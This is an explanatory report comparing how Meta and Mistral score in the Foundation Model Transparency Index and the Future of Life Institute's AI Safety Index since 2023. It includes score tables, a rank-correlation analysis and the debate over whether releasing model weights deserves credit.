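# Open-weight AI developers in transparency indices and safety scorecards: how Meta and Mistral are rated and why

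## Open-weight models and the two kinds of developer rating

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, and Mistral, a French start-up, both became known in AI largely for publishing such models. Since 2023, outside groups have published ratings of AI developers. Transparency indices rate how much a developer discloses about its models and practices, while safety scorecards rate how well it assesses and limits the harm its models could do. The main examples are the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), led from Stanford University, and the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from advanced technology. Meta came first in the FMTI in 2023 and got an F in the AI Safety Index in December 2024.

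### Weights and what a download allows

A language model turns text into numbers, runs them through a long calculation and turns the result back into text. The weights are the fixed numbers in that calculation, usually billions of them. They start out close to random, and during training the developer adjusts them in small steps, over many examples, towards values that give better predictions. The model's abilities, from grammar to chemistry, depend on those values. To run the model, a person needs the weights, the architecture (the layout of the calculation) and a program that carries out the calculation.

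The weights are the expensive part of a model to produce, and someone who downloads them pays none of that cost. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites IBM's estimate that one of its Granite models, with about eight billion weights, cost $10 million to build. Data processing took $4 million of that, and the rest went on trial runs, the main training run and further training afterwards.

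The weights of a closed model stay on machines that the developer or a partner controls. Customers send requests over the internet, usually through an application programming interface (API), and get answers back. An API was the most common way to release the models that Stanford's annual AI Index tracked in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026).

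A person who holds the weights can do several things that this customer cannot, starting with running the model in private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people can use downloaded weights on their own computers or cloud accounts, so a hospital can ask a model about its patients without sending any data to the company that made it. This privacy also means that the company has no logs that could reveal a user planning a fraud. A researcher with the weights can also record the intermediate steps of the model's calculation and test which of them produce a given answer, while a customer of a closed service sees only the output.

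Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts, or a broadcaster on recordings in a language with few speakers. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but they choose the method and can screen the examples, whereas someone with the weights can fine-tune the model without anyone's consent.

The holder can also keep the model for good. A closed developer can change or withdraw a model overnight, whether or not its customers agree. No one can recall weights once they are public, which protects a business that has built on them but also prevents a developer from taking the model back if it later discovers a dangerous ability.

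Safeguards are the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Some are in the weights themselves, because the developer has trained the model to refuse. Others are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs, and a user who runs the model at home can leave these switched off. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how governments and companies handle open-weight models, warns that users can also get past the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning the model or by jailbreaking it (wording a request so that the model fails to refuse). A licence may forbid this, but it works only if someone finds out about the breach and acts on it.

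Not everyone can run large open-weight models, since they need costly hardware. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best result on a single server ten points below the top score on a widely used index of model capability, and the best on a single graphics chip 23 points below. In Mozilla's developer survey, infrastructure and computing costs were the most common complaint, at 27 per cent. The full freedoms of open weights are therefore available mostly to people with a budget, although renting cloud machines considerably reduces the amount they need.

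### Open-weight, open-source and transparent

Companies and newspapers often call any downloadable model "open-source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, uses the term more strictly. Under its *Open Source AI Definition*, weights count as open-source only if the developer also supplies the code that produced them and information about the training data. In its questions and answers on version 1.0, the organisation argues that people who want to modify an AI system properly need the weights, the software that prepared the data and trained the model, and all the training data that the developer can legally share.

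By that standard, an open-weight model is roughly a finished cake, and an open-source model is the cake with its recipe and most of the ingredients. Slides on the definition from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a European network for organisations that manage open-source software, list Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral among the systems that fall short of it. They give OLMo, a research model from the Allen Institute for AI, as an example of open-source AI. Few prominent releases go that far. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe the definition requires, though it also describes a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code for a national model together.

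Openness and transparency are also easy to confuse. Wan and colleagues use "openness" for public access to at least the weights of a model and "transparency" for public access to information, and a company can provide either without the other. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) points out that Meta published the weights of Llama 4 in 2025 but no technical report on it. Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, did not release the weights of its Palmyra X5 model but told the FMTI team that the model had cost around $7–8 million to build.

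Releasing a model's weights discloses some facts about it, because anyone who has the weights can count them and work out the architecture, even if the developer documents neither. But studying the weights won't produce a reliable list of the books and websites in the training data, or show how many people use the model or what tests the developer ran before release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which is otherwise favourable to open release, says the benefits depend on how much data, code and documentation the developer shares along with the weights.

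### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which other people build products. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, who thought that the companies behind these models were becoming more secretive, launched the FMTI in October 2023. Their stated purpose, in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), was to get developers to share more about how they build and deploy their models. They deliberately measure disclosure, not conduct. A company that admits to paying its data workers less than a living wage still earns the point for admitting it, as Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) explains. The researchers do the scoring themselves, on 100 questions about each company's flagship model, which represents the company in the index. For the 2025 edition, companies that submitted reports on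 their own practices chose their flagships in consultation with the team. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed 89.4 per cent of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Each company could then contest the draft scores. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists an advisory board that includes the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Kevin Klyman, a member of the 2025 team, took a job at Google in October 2025, and the team reports that it had already settled the scores by then.

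### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published its first AI Safety Index in 2024 and has updated it three times, most recently in July 2026. The index assesses companies' conduct, meaning whether they test their models for dangerous abilities, protect people from present harms, govern themselves sensibly and have any plan for controlling systems far more capable than today's. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the institute gathered evidence on nine companies from published documents, test results and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts used this evidence to give letter grades, and the institute published the averages but kept each expert's grades confidential. Most of the seven are professors, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation, and David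 Krueger of the University of Montreal initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk. This panel is likely to give heavy weight to unlikely but catastrophic outcomes, which the institute wants, since "existential safety" is one of the six areas it has them grade. The grades will be less useful to readers who think such outcomes far-fetched.

### Who uses the results

Journalists use both ratings mostly for their headline findings. The Future of Life Institute lists *The New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and Reuters among the outlets that covered earlier editions of its index. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a radio item on the July edition, led with the charge that leading companies had weakened their promises. A radio summary of nine companies is likely to leave out all the technical detail about released weights, which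 is one reason that how a rating handles weights deserves more attention than it usually gets.

The FMTI's influence on policy is better documented, though the documentation comes from its own team. Wan and colleagues write that policymakers incorporated the 2023 edition into the transparency requirements of the European Union's AI Act and into a United States congressional bill, the Foundation Model Transparency Act. They also report that some companies set up internal procedures to answer the index's questions. The Future of Life Institute makes recommendations to each company it grades. In 2026 it recommended that Mistral publish a full safety framework (a developer's rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which protections) and that Meta strengthen its whistleblower protections.

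Customers are a third audience. *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, advises companies to use the FMTI's findings to draw up questions for their suppliers about what data went into the model, what happens to the information users type in, and who watches for problems after launch. In the magazine's example, a law firm that summarises contracts with AI needs to know how the supplier stores the documents. If the firm runs an open-weight model on its own server, the documents need not go to the supplier at all, but neither a score out of 100 nor a letter grade shows this difference.

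### One release, two verdicts

Releasing a model's weights can raise a developer's transparency score and lower its safety grade. The FMTI team awards a point to a company that lets anyone download the weights of its newest model. An expert grading the same company on safety may lower its grade because it can no longer monitor users, keep its filters in place or withdraw the model if something goes wrong.

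The two ratings measure different things, so a developer can score well on one and badly on the other without contradiction, but they overlap. Several of the FMTI's questions concern risk, such as whether a company discloses its safety testing. The Future of Life Institute also counts disclosure towards safety, and the 2026 edition of its scorecard praises Anthropic, a closed developer, for "industry-leading transparency". If disclosure is good for safety, and publishing weights is a form of disclosure, then a safety panel has some reason to reward the release of weights as well as a reason to punish it. The strength of each reason depends partly on facts about what outsiders learn from released weights and what harm people do with them.

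Meta and Mistral are good cases on which to test this because both have a reputation for openness and appear in both ratings. Meta has the longer record, since the FMTI team has scored it in all three editions. Mistral was the only company based in the European Union in the 2025 edition. Neither company is purely open. Mistral released the weights of Mixtral but offered Mistral Medium 3 only through an API, and Meta, after years of publishing Llama, released closed models in 2026. In 2025, the FMTI team assessed Llama 4, an open-weight model, as Meta's flagship and Medium 3 as Mistral's. Mistral's score in that edition was therefore not based on an open-weight model, and Wan and colleagues count Mistral among the closed developers when they compare the two groups.

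Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, also publish weights and appear in both ratings. Judged by usage, they may now matter more than Meta and Mistral. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open-weight in August 2026, and that Chinese developers had built seven of the eight. But the FMTI team first scored DeepSeek and Alibaba in 2025, so there are no scores from earlier editions to show how their standing changed. This report uses them mainly to check whether a pattern in Meta's or Mistral's grades comes from releasing weights or from something particular to the company.

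## What the ratings have said about Meta and Mistral since 2023

Meta appears in every edition of both ratings. The FMTI has scored Mistral twice, and the Future of Life Institute's panels have graded it only once, in July 2026. The safety grades cover the whole company rather than a single model. The number beside each letter grade is the panel's average on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

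| Rating and date | Company | Model assessed | Weights open? | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMTI, October 2023 | Meta | Llama 2 | Yes | 54 | 1st of 10 |
| FMTI, May 2024 | Meta | Llama 2 70B | Yes | 60 | 6th of 14 |
| FMTI, May 2024 | Mistral | Mistral 7B | Yes | 55 | 9th of 14 |
| FMTI, December 2025 | Meta | Llama 4 | Yes | 31 | 9th of 13 |
| FMTI, December 2025 | Mistral | Medium 3 | No | 18 | 11th of 13 |
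| AI Safety Index, December 2024 | Meta | Whole company | – | F (0.65) | 6th of 6 |
| AI Safety Index, July 2025 | Meta | Whole company | – | D (1.06) | 5th of 7 |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Meta | Whole company | – | D (1.10) | 6th of 8 |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Meta | Whole company | – | D+ (1.32) | 4th of 9 |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Mistral | Whole company | – | F (0.33) | 9th of 9 |

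Meta has finished ahead of Mistral in every edition that rated both. Its results have worsened in the transparency index and improved in the safety index. Its worst safety result came in the first edition, in December 2024. *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum, reports that Anthropic received the best overall grade that year, a C, while the other five companies received a D+ or lower, with Meta "flat out failing".

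The Future of Life Institute lists July 2026 as its latest edition, and Exame still treated the 2025 FMTI as current in October 2026. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a more recent project, which found that open-weight models did worst when working as autonomous agents. The project tests models rather than grading the companies behind them.

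### What the two companies released

Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model in February 2023 and let the public download Llama 2 that July. It released the weights of Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 4 a year later. But in April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model, then published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, in August.

Mistral has released both open and closed models for most of its history. It became known for the open Mistral 7B in September 2023. It later kept Medium 3 closed but published the weights of Medium 3.5. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) describes the licence for Medium 3.5 as a modified MIT licence with a revenue carve-out. The ordinary MIT licence lets anyone use the material for nearly any purpose, but a revenue carve-out withholds those terms from companies that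 earn above some limit. Mistral announced that it would publish the weights of Large 4 later, on 27 October 2026, which is too late to affect any of the ratings.

The FMTI's latest scores for both companies are therefore out of date. Meta's is for a model that predates the Muse series. Mistral's score of 18 is for a closed model and does not apply to that model's successor, Medium 3.5, which anyone can download.

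### Comparing one FMTI edition with another

Meta's FMTI score rose from 54 to 60, then fell to 31. Its transparency probably changed less sharply than its score did, and its decline relative to other companies started before its score fell.

The researchers scored the same Meta model on the same 100 questions in October 2023 and May 2024, but they changed how they collected the answers. For the first edition, they searched the internet for what companies had published. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) explains that for the second, they asked each company to report on every question, and the reports could include facts the company had never made public. Developers supplied new information on an average of 16.6 questions each, which accounts for much of the rise in the average score from 37 to 58.

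The eight developers that took part both times gained an average of 19 points, but Meta gained only six, reaching 60. Although Meta had led the first edition, it still had plenty of room to improve, since a group that included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, scored 85 in May 2024. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, rose from 25 to 75, overtaking Meta.

The December 2025 edition is much harder to compare with the earlier ones. Wan and colleagues report that 55 of its 100 questions were new and only nine were unchanged. The team rewrote, split or merged old questions to produce the other 36, often making them stricter. Previously a developer could get a point for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the specific abilities it had trained for in the later stages of development. A company could lose points while disclosing the same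 facts as before, so Meta's fall from 60 to 31 does not mean that it withdrew half of what it used to publish.

Comparing companies with one another is safer, because they all faced the new questions. Among the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, the median change was a loss of six points. IBM and Writer improved, while Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, the two largest falls. The new questions probably don't explain all of that, unless they happened to suit these two companies especially badly. Meta was 17 points above that edition's average in 2023, two above in 2024 and about ten below in 2025. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, it ranked first in 2023 and last in 2025.

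Mistral's 37-point fall is difficult to interpret because several things changed at once. There were new questions, the team assessed a closed model instead of an open one, and Mistral stopped submitting its own report, so the researchers compiled one from public material. Anthropic also stopped submitting a report but lost only five points, so a missing report need not cause a large drop for a company that publishes a lot anyway. Working out how much of Mistral's fall came from the switch to a closed model requires a separate calculation.

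A difference of one place in the rankings means little. In 2025, DeepSeek ranked one place above Meta because it scored 32 points to Meta's 31, a difference of one answer. Companies' replies to their draft scores raised the average by almost ten points, so a firm with a diligent policy team could gain several places by replying.

### Meta's rise and Mistral's first grade

The safety index's editions are also hard to compare. The number of companies grew from six to nine over the four editions, and the review panel changed each time. The last two editions are the easiest to compare, because six of the seven reviewers in July 2026 had also served in December 2025 and the number of indicators went from 35 to 37. But each reviewer decides how much weight to give the evidence, so without the individual grades, outsiders cannot tell how much of a small change in a company's grade came from the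 change in reviewers.

Meta rose from sixth to fourth between those two editions, but it would have done so even with its old score of 1.10, because the two companies directly above it fell. In December 2025 the bottom five companies were almost level, with scores ranging from 0.98 for Alibaba to 1.17 for xAI. By the following July, xAI had dropped to 0.65 and Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had dropped from 1.12 to 0.88.

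Meta's score did rise, which is better evidence of improvement than its rank. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta had a higher average in the second. The other seven fell, some only slightly (Anthropic went from 2.67 to 2.66) and some by half a point. More lenient grading would have raised other companies' scores too, so the reviewers evidently saw some improvement in Meta's conduct.

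The letter grades can also mislead, because a small change in score can change the grade. Meta's score of 1.32 was just above the 1.3 cutoff for a D+. In the same edition, OpenAI fell from C+ to C because its average dropped by 0.03, from 2.31 to 2.28. Meta's new grade is still poor, and its score is well below the 2.01 of Google DeepMind in third place.

Mistral has only one safety grade, a 0.33, which was the lowest of the nine companies' scores. The next lowest was DeepSeek's 0.47. The Future of Life Institute's own table puts Z.ai fifth and DeepSeek eighth, but an AFP report, which NDTV carried as *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, reverses them. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that he was "very disappointed" to see a European company come last. Mistral rejected the method, saying that the index penalises open-source efforts such as its own, according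 to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

That complaint probably isn't the whole explanation, since Meta came fourth after years of publishing Llama, although by July 2026 it also had a closed flagship model. The comparison counts somewhat against Mistral, but two companies are too few to isolate the effect of releasing weights.

### How closely the two ratings agree

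Meta's first place in one rating and last place in the other made the early editions look like opposites. Spearman's rank correlation is a standard way to put a number on this. It compares the order of the same companies in two lists and gives 1 if the orders match, −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other, and something near 0 if they have little to do with each other. The formula, for lists without ties, is:

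ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies on both lists, d is the difference between a company's two ranks, and Σ means adding up the squared differences for all the companies. Squaring stops positive and negative differences from cancelling out and makes one large difference count for more than several small ones.

The FMTI of December 2025 and the AI Safety Index of July 2026 have the largest overlap, with eight companies in common. The first step is to rank only these eight, from 1 to 8, in each list.

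| Company | FMTI score | FMTI rank | Safety score | Safety rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 41 | 2 | 2.01 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 2.28 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | 0.47 | 7 | −3 | 9 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | 1.32 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | 0.87 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral | 18 | 7 | 0.33 | 8 | −1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 8 | 0.65 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

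The squared rank differences add up to 18, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 18)/(8 × 63), or about 0.79. Half of that 18 comes from DeepSeek, which did tolerably on transparency and badly on safety.

The same calculation for the FMTI of December 2025 and the AI Safety Index of the same month, with seven companies in common, gives 0.71. The earlier pairs share only four: Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Between the FMTI of October 2023 and the safety grades of December 2024 the correlation is −1.0, a perfect reversal, and between the FMTI of May 2024 and those same grades it is −0.4. (OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a D+ in December 2024, with Google DeepMind slightly ahead. If they had finished the other way round, the first figure would be −0.8 and the second −0.2.)

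With four companies, two unrelated rankings would match or reverse perfectly one time in twelve. Nine of the 24 possible orders give a correlation of −0.4 or lower, so a result in that range is not evidence of a relationship. The later figures are somewhat stronger evidence. Unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.71 about 9% of the time with seven companies, and one at least as far as 0.79 about 3% of the time with eight. These two results are not independent, because both use the same FMTI scores and mostly the same safety reviewers.

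The ratings also cover different periods. The first FMTI and the first safety grades came out fourteen months apart. The institute released its winter 2025 edition on 2 December 2025 (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*), using evidence gathered until 8 November. The FMTI also came out that December, but it describes the models that were flagships in May. The July 2026 safety grades came more than a year after May 2025, long enough for Meta to have replaced Llama 4.

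The correlation also switches from negative to positive among the original four companies alone, going from −1.0 and −0.4 to 0.8 for both of the later pairs, so the switch does not come from the new companies in the later lists. Nearly all of the change was in the FMTI, which ranked the four in the order Meta, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic in 2023 and in the reverse order in 2025. The safety panels have put Anthropic first and Meta last of the four in every edition, and only OpenAI and Google have changed places. The two ratings therefore drew closer mainly because Meta lost its lead on transparency. Meta's higher safety score did not contribute, because it did not move the company past any of the other three.

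The two ratings also agree mostly about the top companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google take the first three places among the shared companies in both later comparisons. Without them, the correlation drops from 0.79 to 0.2 for the July 2026 grades and from 0.71 to −0.4 for the December 2025 grades. These lower figures cover only five and four companies respectively, so they prove little by themselves, but they are a reason not to read 0.79 as a sign that the two ratings agree in any detail about Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developers.

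Part of the agreement between the transparency and safety rankings may have more to do with whether companies respond to raters than with how transparent or safe they are. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI sent no report to the FMTI team in 2025, and Axios lists the same four as the companies that did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026. They filled the bottom four places in that year's safety index, and among the eight companies in the worked example they came fourth, sixth, seventh and eighth on transparency. Raters have less to credit when a company doesn't respond, which would lower both results. Companies with little to show may also be less likely to reply. Meta did not complete the institute's survey for the December 2025 edition but did for the next one, in which its score rose.

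## The view that released weights deserve credit

Anyone can check whether a company's weights are available to download, even if the company doesn't answer a rater's questionnaire. Wan and colleagues count open weights among six FMTI indicators that depend on something public by nature, such as a change log or terms of use. Ease of verification is a modest reason to reward a release. A bigger one, according to supporters of open models, is that outsiders are much better at finding and fixing a model's faults when they have a copy of it.

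### The case for openness

More than 1,800 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in the autumn of 2023. Early signatories included Arthur Mensch and two colleagues from Mistral, as well as Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta. The signatories accept that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly. They argue that closed models carry the same risks, and that experience shows "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". They call it naive at best to think that only tight private control can protect society from large-scale harm.

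One argument for crediting released weights is that they let outsiders check a developer's claims more thoroughly. Suppose a developer reports that its closed model refuses nearly all requests for help with fraud. A researcher who doubts this can send requests through the API, but she may not be able to tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the request. If the company updates the model next month, nobody can repeat her test. With the weights, she can test a fixed copy and publish her prompts and settings, and another laboratory can run the same test on the same copy years later. If they find that the model refuses in English but complies in Welsh, they can try to train the fault out and share the repaired version without asking the developer. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, argues that without the weights and the training data, outsiders have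 to take many of the claims in a developer's report on trust.

Supporters also value the privacy of running a model on their own machines. EleutherAI thinks it would be a "massive breach of user trust" for the host of an open model to monitor users secretly, whereas a safety panel may mark a developer down for being unable to monitor them.

The signatories also fear that governments will rush into the wrong kind of regulation and concentrate power over AI in a few companies, and they want to make it easier for new developers to enter the market. When the United States Commerce Department asked for comments on open models, Mozilla (2024) argued that openness is vital to competition, accountability and innovation. It also disputed that "unknown unknown" security risks justify limits on access.

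Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a more commercial case in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing* reports that his main motive was his experience of building on Apple's platform. A business that builds on another company's closed model similarly has to follow that company's rules. Zuckerberg also said that Meta's models would have to stay open "generation after generation" to become the industry standard.

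Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* gives a less flattering account of Meta's strategy, in which Meta releases capable models to turn what its closed competitors sell into a cheap commodity, while keeping its most advanced systems to itself. A selfish motive doesn't make Zuckerberg's argument wrong, but it suggests that Meta will publish weights only while doing so suits its business. A year after the Llama 3.1 release, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan (2025) links this caution to his concern about the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Meta later launched its first Muse model as a closed model. Mistral had also kept Medium 3 closed, despite its complaint that the AI Safety Index penalises open-source efforts.

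The joint statement is weaker on evidence than on principle. Its signatories appeal to experience "time and time again" without citing a case, and they admit that they disagree about how developers should manage and release open models. Their argument supports giving outsiders access in general more clearly than it supports releasing any particular model. Repairs are also limited, because a corrected version doesn't help people who keep using the old one. Still, open weights have a real advantage in that outsiders can repeat a test on an unchanged copy, and a company that offers only an API would have to make special arrangements to allow this.

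### How the FMTI team awards points

The FMTI's 100 indicators are yes-or-no questions worth one point each. The 34 upstream questions cover what goes into a model, mainly data and computing power. The 30 model questions cover its properties, abilities, risks and release, and the 36 downstream questions cover how people use it and how the company responds to problems. For each question, the team writes a short definition, notes on what counts as a sufficient answer and an example of a good one. A company gets the point if it satisfies the notes, with no partial credit.

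For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* in 2025, seven companies wrote their own reports, usually within four to six weeks. For the other six, the researchers searched company websites, technical papers and code repositories, with help from an AI agent that found useful material they had missed. They used only what the companies had published, so a newspaper's account of a company's training data would not earn that company a point. Of the companies the researchers approached, 30 per cent agreed to submit reports, down from 74 per cent a year earlier.

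After two researchers had scored each answer, the companies had a week to send a first response to the drafts. They clarified or corrected an average of 18.9 answers, and AI21 Labs gained 19 points at this stage.

Four questions cover access to the model: whether its weights are openly released, whether the company explains how outside researchers can get free API credits, whether it discloses any special access it grants, and which agent protocols the model supports. (Agent protocols are standards for connecting AI agents to other software and to one another.) A closed company can do as well on these questions as an open one. In 2025, eight companies got exactly two of the four points, and half of those companies were open. Meta earned its two points for Llama 4's weights and for research credits, while Google earned two for research credits and agent protocols.

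Many signatories of the joint statement would probably find this a strange way to value free credits relative to released weights. A researcher can do almost anything with a model if she has its weights, while free credits only let her query it for as long as the company allows.

### Points that a release makes easier

A release helps most with questions about the model's design. One question covers basic properties, including size and type of architecture, and another covers the architecture in detail. Wan and colleagues' results for this group of questions imply that all five open developers earned both points. Among the eight closed developers, only Writer earned the first and none earned the second. Google told the team that details of computing power and architecture could expose trade secrets and help rivals reverse-engineer its models. A developer that publishes weights has already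 given up much of that secrecy, so it loses little by describing the design.

Weights also help outsiders reproduce a company's tests, but the team doesn't award the points for weights alone. Since 2025, a company has had to publish the code and prompts it used. Only AI21 Labs and IBM, both open developers, did this for tests of their models' capabilities. Only IBM did it for tests of risk, and no company did it for tests of its safeguards. IBM was also the only company to release code that others could use to train and run its model. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba published weights in 2025 but earned none of these points.

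Releasing weights does not directly help answer most of the upstream questions, such as what a company paid its data workers or how much water its data centres used.

### Points that a release makes harder

Other questions assume that the developer can see how people use its model. Five cover usage, such as how much the model is used and in which countries. Seven cover impact, including which products rely on the model and which governments have contracts for it. But when people run a model on their own machines, the developer has no logs of what they do.

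The team made two allowances for missing information in 2025. Some questions now cover only the distribution channels "for which the developer has usage data". A company can also earn a point by admitting that it lacks the information and naming the party that holds it. The second rule seems to have mattered a good deal. Writer got all five usage points, although Wan and colleagues found that no company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. IBM and Writer both explained that the businesses using their models hold much of this information.

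The rule suits a company that knows its customers. It is less useful to a developer whose model anyone can download anonymously, because there may be no one to name. Alibaba and DeepSeek got none of the twelve points for usage and impact. But IBM, which also publishes weights, got ten, and closed developers averaged about three, much like open ones. Reluctance to disclose probably explains more of the low scores than a lack of logs does. Meta, for example, could have reported on its own consumer app but earned only one point.

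Enforcement raises a similar difficulty. Two of the five questions about acceptable use policies (rules on what people may do with a model) are about how a company enforces its policy and how often. A company with an API can suspend a customer's account, while the developer of a downloaded model can rely only on its licence. Meta's only points on these five questions were the two that every company earned, for saying who may use its model and for what purposes. It got none for enforcement.

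Meta's results in the groups that a release affects most are for Llama 4, which was open, and Mistral's are for Medium 3, which was closed.

| Group of questions | Likely effect of releasing weights | Points available | Meta | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model information | Easier | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Model access | Easier | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Usage data | Harder | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Impact | Harder | 7 | 1 | 1 |
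| Monitoring after release | Partly harder | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Acceptable use policy | Partly harder | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Meta leads Mistral by five points to one in the first two groups, and Mistral leads by seven to five in the other four. This fits the idea that releasing weights raises scores in some groups and lowers them in others, but the evidence is weak because the companies differ in other ways, and Meta wrote its own report while Mistral did not.

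Releasing a model's weights doesn't always make it harder for a developer to answer questions about what happens downstream. One question is whether a company gives other developers built-in or recommended protections against adversarial attacks (attempts to trick a model into misbehaving). An open developer can publish filters and instructions as readily as a closed one. Meta and Mistral each earned four of the five points for this and other downstream safeguards.

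### Theft of weights that anyone can download

The FMTI asks whether a company discloses how it prevents people from copying a model's weights, or releasing them to the public, without permission. The question seems odd for an open model such as Llama 4, whose weights no longer need protection from theft once Meta has put them online.

The definition makes no exception for open models, and a developer that publishes its weights can still earn the point. Eight companies earned it in 2025, including IBM and AI21 Labs, but Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. An open developer has something to disclose because it needs to guard a model before release, when a thief could take a version whose safeguards are unfinished. It may also have other models to guard that it never intends to publish.

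Mistral also earned the point, its only one in the group on model safeguards. Some companies worry that describing their security will weaken it. Wan and colleagues think the level of detail they ask for carries little risk. They note that Anthropic and Google answered this question, though both cite security when declining to answer others.

A safety panel could reasonably count released weights against a developer. If stealing a model is dangerous because it gives criminals the weights, publishing the weights is dangerous for the same reason. The FMTI team avoids having to weigh this risk by scoring only disclosure, so a company can earn one point for explaining how it kept its weights secret and another for releasing them.

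### Ratings of openness itself

Some assessments measure openness directly and count released weights for much more. The Open Source Initiative's definition is a pass-or-fail test, and both Llama and Mistral's Mixtral fail it. Llama fails because of its licence as well as its missing training data. Entrepreneur reports that the organisation objected to the "open source" label for Llama 2 in July 2023 because Meta restricts how people can use the model. It still held this view in February 2025, when it published a post called "Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source", which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites.

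A pass-or-fail test gives a model with open weights but no open data the same result as a model with neither. Graded ratings can distinguish between the two. The European Open Source AI Index and the Model Openness Framework both check which parts of a model, such as its weights, data, code and documentation, the developer has made available.

Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* sets out a points system that is easy to compare with the FMTI. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, scores each model from 0 to 3 on six items, for a maximum of 18 points:

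- access to the weights, and the licence for them
- access to the training data, and the licence for that
- disclosure of the training method, and the licence for the training code

The two data scores are averages across the main training run and later training stages. Artificial Analysis then converts the total to a scale of 0 to 100.

A closed model with an ordinary API gets 2 points for access and none for its licence. If the developer publishes the weights under a licence with no meaningful limits, the model gets 3 points for each. The release therefore adds 4 of the 18 possible points, or 22 per cent, while the FMTI's open-weights question is worth 1 per cent. A more restrictive licence reduces the gain, to a single point if it forbids commercial use. Releasing weights alone can earn at most a third of the maximum, because the other two-thirds depend on data and method, which open-weight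 developers often keep private.

On this scale, Mistral Medium 3 would get the 2 points for access. It would probably get few others, because Mistral earned no FMTI points for its data, its training methods or the model's architecture. Medium 3.5, whose weights are released, would get the full 3 for access but presumably fewer for the licence, because of its revenue carve-out. Llama 4 would also get 3 for access, lose some credit for Meta's licence and gain at least a point for its published architecture. Both open models would score higher than Medium 3 but well below a model with open data and code.

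### EleutherAI's criticism of the FMTI

The sharpest early criticism of the FMTI came from people who thought it gave too little credit for openness. *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, Gyges and colleagues, 2023) appeared on EleutherAI's blog within days of the index's first edition. In his introduction to the critique, Nathan Lambert defined transparency as "openness in good faith". The dispute was largely among supporters of open models. Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron, two of the critics, signed the joint statement on openness, as did Shayne Longpre of the FMTI team.

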